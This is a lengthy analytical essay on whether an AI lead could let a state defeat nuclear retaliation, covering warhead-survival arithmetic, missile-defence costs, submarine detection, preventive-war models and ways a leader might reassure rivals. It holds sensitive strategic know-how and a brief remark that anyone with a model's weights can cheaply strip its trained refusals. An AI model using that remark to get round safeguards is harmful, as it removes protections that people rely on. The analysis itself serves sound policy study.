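| 300 | 90% | 80% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 300 | 99% | None | 3 | 95% |
| 300 | 99% | 80% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 80% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 600 | 99% | 80% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 1,500 | 99% | 80% | 3 | 95% |

The attacker would have to destroy about 99.98 percent of 300 warheads before launch to push the chance below 1 percent. The last two rows roughly match China's arsenal. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect that arsenal to grow from about 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035.

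The formula assumes independent failures, but real ones would often come in groups. Winter-Levy said that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose 100 of the follower's 300 are on a single submarine, which the attacker has a 1 percent chance of missing. The expected number of arrivals is still 0.6, but the chance that at least one arrives falls to 34 percent because those 100 warheads now survive or are destroyed together. If the submarine escapes, about 20 warheads arrive. Even a small chance of losing twenty cities might deter a government that would risk losing one.

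An error that affects the whole plan would be worse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the AI locating the weapons has a hidden flaw or that the follower has fooled it with decoys, and that in either case the attack destroys only half of the 300 warheads. Then 150 survive and 30 get through the defences. The expected number of warheads that arrive rises from 0.6 to about 3.5.

An attacker could not practise enough to rule out such flaws. To be 95 percent confident that a method works at least 99 percent of the time, the attacker would need about 300 successful trials in a row. A navy can follow foreign submarines in peacetime, but it cannot rehearse sinking them all at once. An attacker also cannot test malware on a rival's nuclear command network without seeming to start a war. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear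 weapons with complete certainty. Even a president who believed this might not be certain enough to act.

### The argument that AI makes defence cheaper

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented states from meeting these requirements. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an additional weapon with what the other side must pay to neutralise it. In his illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A follower that adds 300 missiles spends $300 million, and the leader must spend $3 billion to intercept them, even if no interceptor misses. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still cost $1 million, the leader would need only $30 million, and building more missiles would no longer protect the follower.

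Pimpale expects AI to lower costs by doing most of the design, software, testing paperwork and management that make military equipment expensive. This would not require superintelligence or better robots. He imagines it happening in the mid-2030s, in either the United States or China, since no other country has both a strong AI industry and a large enough defence budget. The leader could then afford satellites that monitor the oceans and roads, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

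Missile defence is the most important of these projects, because a strong defence could stop the few weapons that a first strike missed. A longer version of the argument, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a leader with a sufficient AI lead would need 2 to 5 years to develop a usable first-strike capability, and that effective missile defences would take 3 to 5 years to build. A leader could therefore be ready in two years only if it had begun those defences before it gained the lead, or was willing to attack without them.

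Another part of his argument comes from the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, they repeated the warning 17 years later. Pimpale draws on their 2017 paper, which found that modern missiles are far more precise than Cold War missiles, and that future ones might miss by only a few metres on average. Attackers could then destroy silos with much smaller warheads that cause little or no fallout. Pimpale estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, a toll he thinks some leaders would accept.

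Better accuracy makes silos more vulnerable with or without AI. If one warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, two independent ones have a 99 percent chance. But accuracy does not help to find submarines. More accurate strikes also lower the death toll only if nobody retaliates, and leaders may object to using any nuclear weapon, however few people it kills.

### How far costs could fall

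Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development take 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take 21 or 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of what they sell, including parts, technicians and launch operations.

If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still have their direct costs, so their products would become only two to three times cheaper. An interceptor that now costs $10 million would cost $3.1 million to $5.1 million, still several times the price of the missile. Making it ten times cheaper would also require cutting the direct costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths, and the interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile. The hundredfold fall in Pimpale's illustration shows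 what a reversal would look like, but the companies' accounts do not show that it is likely.

He replies that some of the direct costs also reflect intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, which the maker must recover from few sales. Military products also involve more paperwork than commercial ones. Savings could therefore exceed threefold, but two small launch companies are weak evidence about the price of mass-produced interceptors.

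Pimpale's more detailed estimates are less favourable to the defence than his illustration. He forecasts that a ground-based interceptor would cost about $3 million after AI had reduced the cost, thirty times the figure in the illustration. Each American interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper. The defender could spread this cost by putting several interceptors in one battery, and could use a single rocket to carry several small vehicles that each hit a different warhead. But the follower could also put several warheads on each missile.

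He estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost about $20 billion. Half of that is for launches, assuming the price falls from $1,600 to $100 per kilogram, and half is for the interceptors themselves, assuming they cost $100,000 each. He thinks this force could fully counter one missed submarine.

Pimpale supposes that stopping one missile might take 10,000 interceptors in orbit, because only those in the right place can reach a missile as it climbs. Stopping ten missiles launched together from the same place would then take 100,000. At his prices, each additional missile in that group would cost the leader about $2 billion to counter, or 2,000 times the price of the missile in his illustration. The same interceptors would also protect against launches elsewhere, so this ratio applies only to missiles fired together from one place, as they would be from a submarine that escaped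 the first strike.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post that takes fast AI progress seriously, gives a lower estimate of more than 1,600 interceptors to stop one North Korean missile, and many times as many for a more modern missile. At Pimpale's prices, even 1,600 would cost $320 million. Winter-Levy cited a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an entire American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

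The existing American missile defense system has only 44 ground-based interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would stop about 96 percent of warheads if misses were independent, but the system would run out of interceptors after eleven warheads.

Manufacturing may be harder to speed up than design. Pimpale acknowledges that building hundreds of thousands of reliable interceptors depends partly on unwritten factory know-how that AI may not be able to supply. Rivals would also see the construction. He notes that the Soviet Union expanded its stockpile in the 1980s in response to American missile defence plans. A follower with several years' notice could build more missiles, improve their decoys and develop weapons against satellites. But he thinks a leader with better AI could respond to each measure faster than the follower could introduce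 new ones.

That reply depends on the leader staying well ahead throughout the project. Suppose the United States begins a five-year programme with a seven-month AI lead. After seven months, China has AI at least as good as the United States had at the start, and more than four years left to use it to make its own missiles and decoys cheaper. The leader's AI will have improved by then, but the favourable cost ratio was based on the assumption that only one side's costs would fall. Pimpale's argument therefore works only if the lead is several years long, or grows rapidly as AI improves itself.

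### Why hiding remains possible

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI would make it easier to find nuclear weapons, but they expect the ability to retaliate to survive in most circumstances. Submarines are hard to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the sea distorts it and mixes it with other noise. Submarines are also becoming quieter, and shipping is making the oceans louder. Nuclear submarines have collided because neither crew could detect the other.

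In the optimistic case for the attacker, AI could detect submarines by combining many faint signals, such as sound, magnetic disturbances and patterns on the sea's surface. Pimpale thinks a dense network of satellites could sometimes reveal submarines, but that underwater drones would still have to follow them continuously. Winter-Levy replies that such drones have limited endurance and that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. Some would have to operate near the follower's coast, where its navy could sabotage them. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

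Mobile launchers seem more vulnerable. Governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than human analysts can examine, and China displays its launchers in public parades, providing images to train an AI system. But the follower can respond without advanced technology by building decoys, hanging netting over roads, driving launchers faster or moving them under cloud cover. During a crisis, it could also attack the satellites used to find them, though this would be a serious provocation.

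Such measures cost the follower less than they cost the attacker to counter, because they only have to create doubt. A decoy works if the attacker cannot fully rule it out, whereas the attacker has to find every real weapon at the same time. Lalwani also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that states could use AI to design better deception.

Even perfect missile defence might not protect the leader, since nuclear weapons can arrive by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles. Pimpale thinks a defender could detect and stop such weapons near coastal cities, which are the only cities they can reach. Guarding ports as well as the sky would still increase the leader's costs.

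Cyberattacks on nuclear command are the hardest threat to assess. The American command system has more than 150 parts. AI might find weaknesses in such a system, and even a short interruption would give an attacker more time to find launchers and submarines. But governments keep backup systems, including some command bunkers about 700 metres underground, and some have prepared for losing contact altogether. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander whether to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a response if the leadership appeared to be dead.

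Followers do not always adapt in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy said the Soviets were slow to respond. Yet the US never became able to destroy all Soviet nuclear weapons at once.

A fast AI breakthrough could open a similar gap before the follower knew about it. For example, an AI system could suddenly make much better use of images the leader already collected, without any visible change to the leader's satellites or factories. The missile defences Pimpale discusses, however, would be impossible to hide. If the leader attacked as soon as it got better at finding weapons, it might surprise the follower, but it would have no new defence against the weapons it missed. The follower would see the leader building that defence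 and start to respond.

### Quick responses and slow ones

A threatened state could change who is allowed to launch its weapons much sooner than it could replace the weapons themselves. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might give launch authority to more people if it feared that AI-controlled drones could kill the president. More countries might build dead-hand systems, perhaps ones that launch unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. As a last resort, they write, a weaker state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which missile defences could not prevent.

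These measures cost little money but increase the chance of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war. Threatening to detonate weapons at home has other problems, because the explosions might harm the country that made the threat more than its enemy, and the enemy could try to destroy the stockpile first. Keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers away from their bases would be safer. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would be most feasible as a surprise in peacetime, when most weapons are in known places. Frequent patrols would reduce that advantage, but they would be expensive and might look like preparations for war.

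Automating retaliation might also make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz describe an experiment in which British members of parliament and members of the public considered a scenario where Russia invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear strikes if NATO came to Estonia's aid. Participants found the threat more convincing, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. Answers to a hypothetical question may not predict what a cabinet would do in a real crisis, but they suggest that a government could use automation to deter others from intervening against its aggression, as well as to deter a disarming strike.

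New hardware takes much longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by researchers associated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in this century. If AI accelerated weapons research, an adversary might find a way to defeat these systems long before the United States could modify them. The researchers would prefer that the United States prepare many different means of retaliation, including some that it has developed but never deployed. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

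Their timetable is a strong objection to relying on major upgrades, but states could install netting, deploy decoys and give submarine commanders new orders in less than ten years. They can also build more of the weapons they already know how to make, as China plans to do. The leader's satellites and interceptors would face slow procurement too, unless AI had made it much faster.

Cheap countermeasures may only delay the loss of a nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that this delay helps a follower that can use it to improve its own AI and develop better protection. On this view, China is probably safe because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a much larger arsenal than China but little ability to compete in AI, so its weapons and economy could gradually become obsolete unless another country helped it. Small nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend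 more on trade, so they would be the easiest to disarm or pressure.

This ranking is one writer's judgement and doesn't estimate how long each country would have, but it shows that the same American lead could affect rivals differently. A country a few months behind in AI might keep its deterrent indefinitely, while one with more warheads but no AI industry might lose confidence in its own.

### If the leader could defeat retaliation, or limit it

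A leader that could reliably prevent nuclear retaliation would no longer face the limit that retaliation places on coercion. Goldstein and Salib write that it might demand tribute from other countries under threat of annihilation, or annex large parts of the world. Pimpale thinks a rival that understood its position might give in without a fight, and the leader would then gain most by making its capability public. American restraint during the atomic monopoly suggests that a government able to make such a threat might not carry it out.

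An AI lead might also bring advantages long before it could stop every warhead. Many academics believe that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, an AI lead that reduced expected harm could make American threats more credible even though Russia or China could still retaliate.

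In the earlier brinkmanship example, the stronger side expected 500 in damage and could hold out until the chance of war reached 2 percent. If better defences cut the expected damage to 50, it could hold out until that chance reached 20 percent. Nobody can say in advance what damage a particular leader would find acceptable, and Winter-Levy regards that as a political question rather than a technical one.

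In the discussion of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a commenter suggested that a power made up largely of AI systems could tolerate enormous destruction because it could restore those systems from backups. The post's author agreed that such an attacker would need a smaller lead, and warned that governments might take more risks with their citizens' lives once machines had replaced those citizens in the economy.

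### Why doubt is dangerous

A follower might doubt its deterrent years before the leader could disarm it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that AI that can reliably find submarines could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. The follower cannot inspect the leader's systems or prove that its own submarines are still hidden. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that both technological progress and beliefs about it affect how much risk states will accept when they bring AI into nuclear operations.

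Uncertainty about whether a strike would work should make the leader hesitate, because even a strike that is 90 percent likely to succeed could lead to retaliation that destroys its cities. The same uncertainty leads the follower to prepare for the worst, because the strike might succeed. It may build more weapons, put more of them on alert, plan to launch on warning, or even consider attacking first. Each of these steps makes the leader more anxious.

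Launching on warning leaves little time to find out whether the warning is real. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarises an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando that recounts two false alarms. In October 1960, an American radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty, but it had detected the moon rising over Norway. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles about 20 minutes away. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and did not report an attack. Orlando thinks new delivery systems could reduce the time to decide to as little as three minutes.

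As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years. With 20 minutes to investigate, its officers mistake one false alarm in a thousand for a real attack, so the risk of a mistaken launch is 1 in 10,000 each year. With five minutes, they mistake one in twenty, and the risk rises to 1 in 200. Cutting the time to five minutes may make the country harder to disarm, but it also makes the country fifty times more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake.

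Giving launch authority to more officers or to a machine creates similar dangers. Winter-Levy also mentioned less obvious ones, such as road accidents involving launchers that drive faster to avoid detection. Governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on what it means or how to hold one another to it.

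### What a leader can do while retaliation remains possible

An intact nuclear deterrent protects a follower only from threats serious enough to make nuclear retaliation believable. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States' existence. Nuclear powers usually avoid nuclear threats in proxy wars. Goldstein and Salib expect the side with stronger conventional forces to win most of these wars, so a country with a large AI lead could start more of them and win more often.

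They apply the argument to an America that has lost the AI race. The United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but China would probably not believe that the United States would fight a nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Snyder and Jervis observed this effect, which is known as the stability-instability paradox. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* includes the paradox among the Cold War ideas that strategists working on AI should study.

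Nuclear threats can fail to deter attacks even on a state's nuclear forces. Russia had warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* describes how Ukraine nevertheless used cheap drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers in Operation Spider's Web. The attack came nowhere near disarming Russia, whose missiles and submarines could still retaliate. An AI leader might conclude that it could destroy a rival's arsenal piece by piece without causing a nuclear war, but a rival that saw the pattern might respond very differently from Russia.

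*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a similar approach to making political demands. The leader could build up overwhelming conventional forces and ask for one limited concession after another, while weakening the follower's industry through cyberattacks that the follower could not trace. Each step would be too small to justify nuclear war. But nobody knows in advance which step would provoke a nuclear response, since that depends on the follower's domestic politics and its political leader's fears and pride.

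Small risks also add up. If each demand has a 2 percent chance of causing nuclear escalation, the leader runs an 18 percent risk over ten demands and a 33 percent risk over twenty. The risk per demand would probably rise as the follower had less left to lose or came to believe the demands would never stop.

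## When a follower would fight before it falls behind, and how a leader can reassure it

A follower that expects to become too weak to resist has a reason to fight while it still can, even if both governments know that a war would leave them worse off than a deal. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they might fail to make the deal. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it will be able to demand better ones later, and no court or police force can hold it to the earlier bargain. Scholars call this a commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept one, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

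In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect an invasion. He gives the example of Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to bargain hard with Washington, though it would not have invaded the United States. China could fear a growing American AI lead in the same way, because it might have to make concessions over Taiwan or trade.

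In Fearon's model, the follower can fight even when each state knows exactly how strong the other is and what the other wants. It expects the leader to demand more later simply because the leader will be able to.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* distinguishes preventive war from pre-emptive war. A pre-emptive attacker strikes because going first improves its chances in the war. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Peace becomes impossible only if the advantage of shooting first exceeds the combined costs of fighting, which is rare.

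### The condition for war

A simplified version of the model shows how much power a follower would have to lose before war made sense. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each period of about a year. The follower would win a war now with probability *a* and a war next year or later with probability *b*. War would reduce its payoff by a share *c* of the stake in every period. The follower gives this year a weight of 1 − δ and all later years together a weight of δ.

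Fighting now is worth *a* − *c* to the follower. To prevent that, the leader can concede the whole stake this year, which is worth 1 − δ. From next year the leader will concede only enough to make the follower indifferent between accepting and fighting. The follower then gets *b* − *c*, or 0 if *b* − *c* is negative, because at worst it loses the whole stake. It therefore fights now if

*a* − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ × (the larger of *b* − *c* and 0)

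With δ = 0.9, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, fighting is worth 0.3, and the follower fights if it expects *b* to fall below about 0.42, a drop of eight percentage points from *a*.

The follower may regard subjugation as worse than losing the stake. For example, a government might value the disputed territory at 1 and the loss of its independence at −1. The limit in the formula then falls from 0 to −1, because the leader can threaten the follower with something worse than losing the territory.

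| Cost of war (*c*) | Fights if *b* will fall below (worst outcome is 0) | Fights if *b* will fall below (worst outcome is −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.45 | Never fights | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | Never fights | 0.33 |
| 1.3 or more | Never fights | Never fights |

Making war more costly has little effect until the cost reaches a limit (0.4 in the middle column and 1.3 in the last), above which the follower prefers even the worst peace to fighting. Below the limit, a higher cost makes war less attractive today, but it also weakens the follower's bargaining position next year, when the leader can exploit its reluctance to fight.

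Nuclear weapons could easily push the cost past either limit. Suppose a limited attack on the leader would cost the follower 0.2, and a nuclear war would cost it 20 more. A 1 percent chance of escalation then raises the expected cost to 0.4. At that level, the follower stays at peace if the worst it faces is losing the stake. If it fears subjugation, it will accept up to about a 5.5 percent chance of escalation. An intact nuclear deterrent, which protects the follower from coercion, therefore also protects the leader from preventive war, unless the follower is confident it can keep the fighting limited.

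The result also depends on who benefits from avoiding a war. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and keeps everything saved by avoiding war, so a very patient follower would fight over almost any lasting loss of power, provided war would still be worth fighting after the loss. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) has the declining state make the offers and keep what is saved. If war would destroy a share *d* of the stake, a very patient declining state fights only when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the fall must exceed 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, the fall would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

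Powell finds the same mechanism in all the commitment problems that Fearon describes. War breaks out when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the stake after each side receives what it could get by fighting.

### What an early attack would achieve

These models assume that the winner of the war settles the dispute permanently. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) objects that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection matters for AI because a follower could destroy American data centres without destroying the knowledge needed to rebuild them. If the leader recovered in three years, the follower would have to decide again whether to attack, and the leader would be angrier.

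Attacks on nuclear programmes have had this weakness. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by secretly pursuing a bomb on a larger scale. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and was at war with Iran within a year. An attack can still be worthwhile if the attacker only needs a delay. A follower that expected to catch up in two years might consider a two-year delay to the leader a success.

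In other cases, states let a rival acquire a dangerous weapon, as the United States did with the Soviet Union's atomic and thermonuclear bombs. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Soviet Union even accepted its own dissolution in 1991 without a major war.

Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the states that attacked them and could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the attackers expected to suffer little harm. A follower that attacked an AI leader would face a stronger state with a nuclear arsenal. The nuclear cases are therefore poor evidence that China would attack the United States.

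Earlier wars between great powers give more reason for concern. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army, which Russia could use to undermine Germany's ally Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody would have expected it to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon is more cautious than Taylor. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war but probably did not cause it by itself.

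Rising states sometimes go to war even though, in theory, they should keep the peace because they will be stronger if they wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Japan had particular reason to doubt that its rise would continue, because the United States had cut off its oil in 1941. American chip controls could put China in a comparable position if they ever led it to expect to be held down rather than to catch up. China is less vulnerable than Japan was, since it can still make chips of its own and its army can function without the best ones.

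### Attacking on suspicion

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Debs and Monteiro develop a theory of such cases in *Known Unknowns* (2014, discussed in Political Violence at a Glance). They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to arm, which a rival may be able to prevent by threatening war. If the rival can see every weapons programme, the threat works and peace lasts, because any state that started one would be attacked before finishing it.

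Hidden programmes remove that protection. A state may try to finish its weapon before anyone notices, and rivals who know this may attack on weak evidence. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more often they will hit states that were not arming. An effective threat of war discourages real programmes, so a larger share of suspicious signs are false alarms.

Suppose the follower in the earlier example thinks the leader may have a secret AI project that would cut the follower's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1. If there is no project, the chance stays at 0.5. With a war cost of 0.2, the follower attacks if it thinks the project is more than 26 percent likely to exist. With a war cost of 0.35, that threshold rises to 63 percent. A follower that expects a low war cost may therefore attack even when the leader probably has no secret project.

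A follower can easily suspect that the leader has an AI project, and the suspicion is hard to disprove because satellites cannot show what a data centre is training. The leader could reveal what it has, but it might lose its advantage by doing so.

Japan faced a similar choice before it attacked Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders refused to compromise because they were sure Japan would not dare to fight. Japan had better intelligence and knew its army was stronger than Europeans believed. If it had explained how it planned to win, the Russians might have made concessions, but they might also have prepared for the attack. A follower with a hidden way to disable the leader's data centres would have the same reason to keep quiet, and the leader might provoke it into fighting without realising the risk.

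### Does racing invite an attack?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the logic of preventive war to the argument that the United States should race China to superintelligence. Supporters of a race usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman grant this for the sake of argument and point out that China can assume the same. An informed Chinese government would then treat an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished.

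They consider ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand how important superintelligence was, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. It might hide its project's progress, but rivals could watch its data centres, electricity use, supply chains and researchers. China might prefer racing to fighting if it thought it had a good chance of winning the race, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

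The better security against spies that many people recommend for AI companies could raise the risk of war. Without it, China could steal American models and erase much of the United States' lead. But if China can't steal the models, it has one less way to keep up and more reason to use force. This would matter only if China was already close to attacking.

The argument is least convincing on why China would accept the danger of nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman reply that China might expect a limited attack, with conventional or cyber weapons, to lead only to a limited war. In the example above, China would attack only if it put the risk of nuclear escalation below about 1 percent, or below 5.5 percent if it expected subjugation. Leaders have sometimes been that optimistic, but assuming such optimism biases the argument towards predicting war. Katzke and Futerman also cite a series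 of war games in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. This is weak evidence because the players did not face real nuclear retaliation.

### How doubt about the lead weakens the motive

A follower can be sure that it is behind and still doubt that this will be fatal. Patell and Guest call a leader's use of AI to threaten another country's survival "trampling." They argue that a rival would start a war to prevent trampling only if it believed that AI can give a country that power at all, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would want to use it in that way.

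The follower's chance of being trampled is the product of the probabilities of each belief. If a Chinese leader thinks each is 70 percent likely once the earlier ones are true, that chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent, which is above the 26 percent at which the follower in the example would attack. If reassurance lowers only the last belief to 50 percent, the chance falls to 24.5 percent and the follower waits. The leader therefore needs only to make the follower somewhat less certain of the worst, not to prove that it is harmless.

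A follower would have even less reason to fight if the leader's advantage were temporary. Patell and Guest note that China might expect to catch up later, so American promises would only have to hold until then. But a leader with a decisive advantage could use it to stop China from catching up.

Doubt can also lead to war, by keeping a follower at the point where a misleading intelligence report would tip it into attacking. The earlier arithmetic depends heavily on how damaging the follower expects that war to be. Patell and Guest say that published estimates of the risk of preventive war over AI vary dramatically.

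Reassurance about trampling would only partly solve Fearon's problem, because a leader that respected China's survival could still bargain harder over everything else. In the table, a credible promise not to trample moves the follower from the last column to the middle one. This prevents a war when war costs 0.45 but makes no difference when it costs only 0.2. To prevent war in that case, the leader would also have to offer better terms on the ordinary dispute.

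### What makes a promise hard to fake

A promise is useful to the follower only if an aggressive leader would not make it too, or would have to keep it anyway. Patell and Guest sort the possible signals by when the leader pays for them:

| Signal | Example | Would an aggressive leader copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: paid now, whatever happens later | Paying researchers to train AI to respect other states' sovereignty | Yes |
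| Instalment cost: paid later, whatever happens | Paying for that work every year | Yes |
| Tied hands: paid only if the leader breaks its promise | A public promise, with its reputation at risk | Yes, but it keeps the promise if breaking it costs more than domination is worth |
| Reducible cost: paid now, recovered by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party would keep or destroy | Yes, but it keeps the promise if the assets are worth more than domination |
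| Foreclosure: domination becomes impossible | AI that cannot help to attack another state | No, if the follower can check |

Spending money is a poor way for a leader to show that it is peaceful, although it can distinguish a serious state from a bluffing one in other disputes. An aggressive leader gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, because it can dominate everyone afterwards, so it will match whatever a peaceful leader spends.

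In Patell and Guest's basic model, by contrast, a leader with tied hands makes the promise whether it is peaceful or aggressive. It keeps the promise if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. The promise doesn't reveal the leader's intentions, but the follower no longer needs to know them. If domination is worth 500 to an aggressive leader and breaking the promise would lose it only 50 in trade and trust, the promise is worthless, and a leader that dominated the world might not care about its reputation anyway.

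Intentions can also change. The president who makes a promise may have left office by the time the country gains its advantage, and a government that has never had such power cannot be sure how it would behave. Patell and Guest therefore prefer combining several weak measures to relying on any single one.

The United States could begin some of these measures soon. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike. The requirement would need to be worded to cover an AI-run attack, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. A 2014 bill would not have covered such an attack, because it defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. American law requires the president to tell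 Congress about covert action, but exceptions can keep most members uninformed for months or longer.

China would have good reason to doubt that such laws would hold. Patell and Guest list American air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 that the White House claimed did not need approval from Congress. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire if China took them as a sign that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

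### Deposits and built-in limits

Stronger guarantees would require the United States to give up some control over its power. Patell and Guest suggest that it could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it has little influence over. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked another state. This avoids the usual problem with a deposit, where the leader can behave well until it gets the money back and then attack.

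The deposit would have to be very large. If AI made the leader's economy many times richer, a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to it, so a share of its chips is a better deposit than a fixed amount of money. The leader might try to take the chips back by force, but the host could be ready to destroy them immediately. The leader would then have to defeat both its main target and the host at the same time.

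Weapons could have built-in limits. An "active shield" would fire only after an enemy attacked, and a missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. Location is fairly easy to check, but either side can deceive a weapon that has to recognise an attack. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. China would also need to know that the United States had no large stock of weapons without such limits.

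Another design would penalise a first strike automatically, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. That penalty applied to a state much weaker than those enforcing it. No leading power has accepted an automatic punishment it could not stop, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to one today.

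### What the follower could check

China would have to confirm that America's known AI systems could not or would not help overpower it, and that there were no hidden ones. Patell and Guest think both would be very hard to confirm. Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals, so inspecting it once would prove little. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Even a harmless model could help design ordinary technology that the military later turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

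Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they want to verify something simpler, that neither country is building superintelligence. They expect such a project to need exceptionally large data centres that look different from civilian ones. Inspectors could then check for it without learning much about ordinary military AI. Inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many small sites, or if better methods reduced the computing power they needed.

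They also argue that verification need not be perfect, because the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but would race if it expected its rival to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do the same.

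That threshold is low because a state gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, each side would race whatever it expected the other to do. Katzke and Futerman chose a low value because they think a winner would face war, loss of control over its AI and a concentration of power at home. A government that thought it could manage those dangers would put a higher value on racing alone and be more inclined to race.

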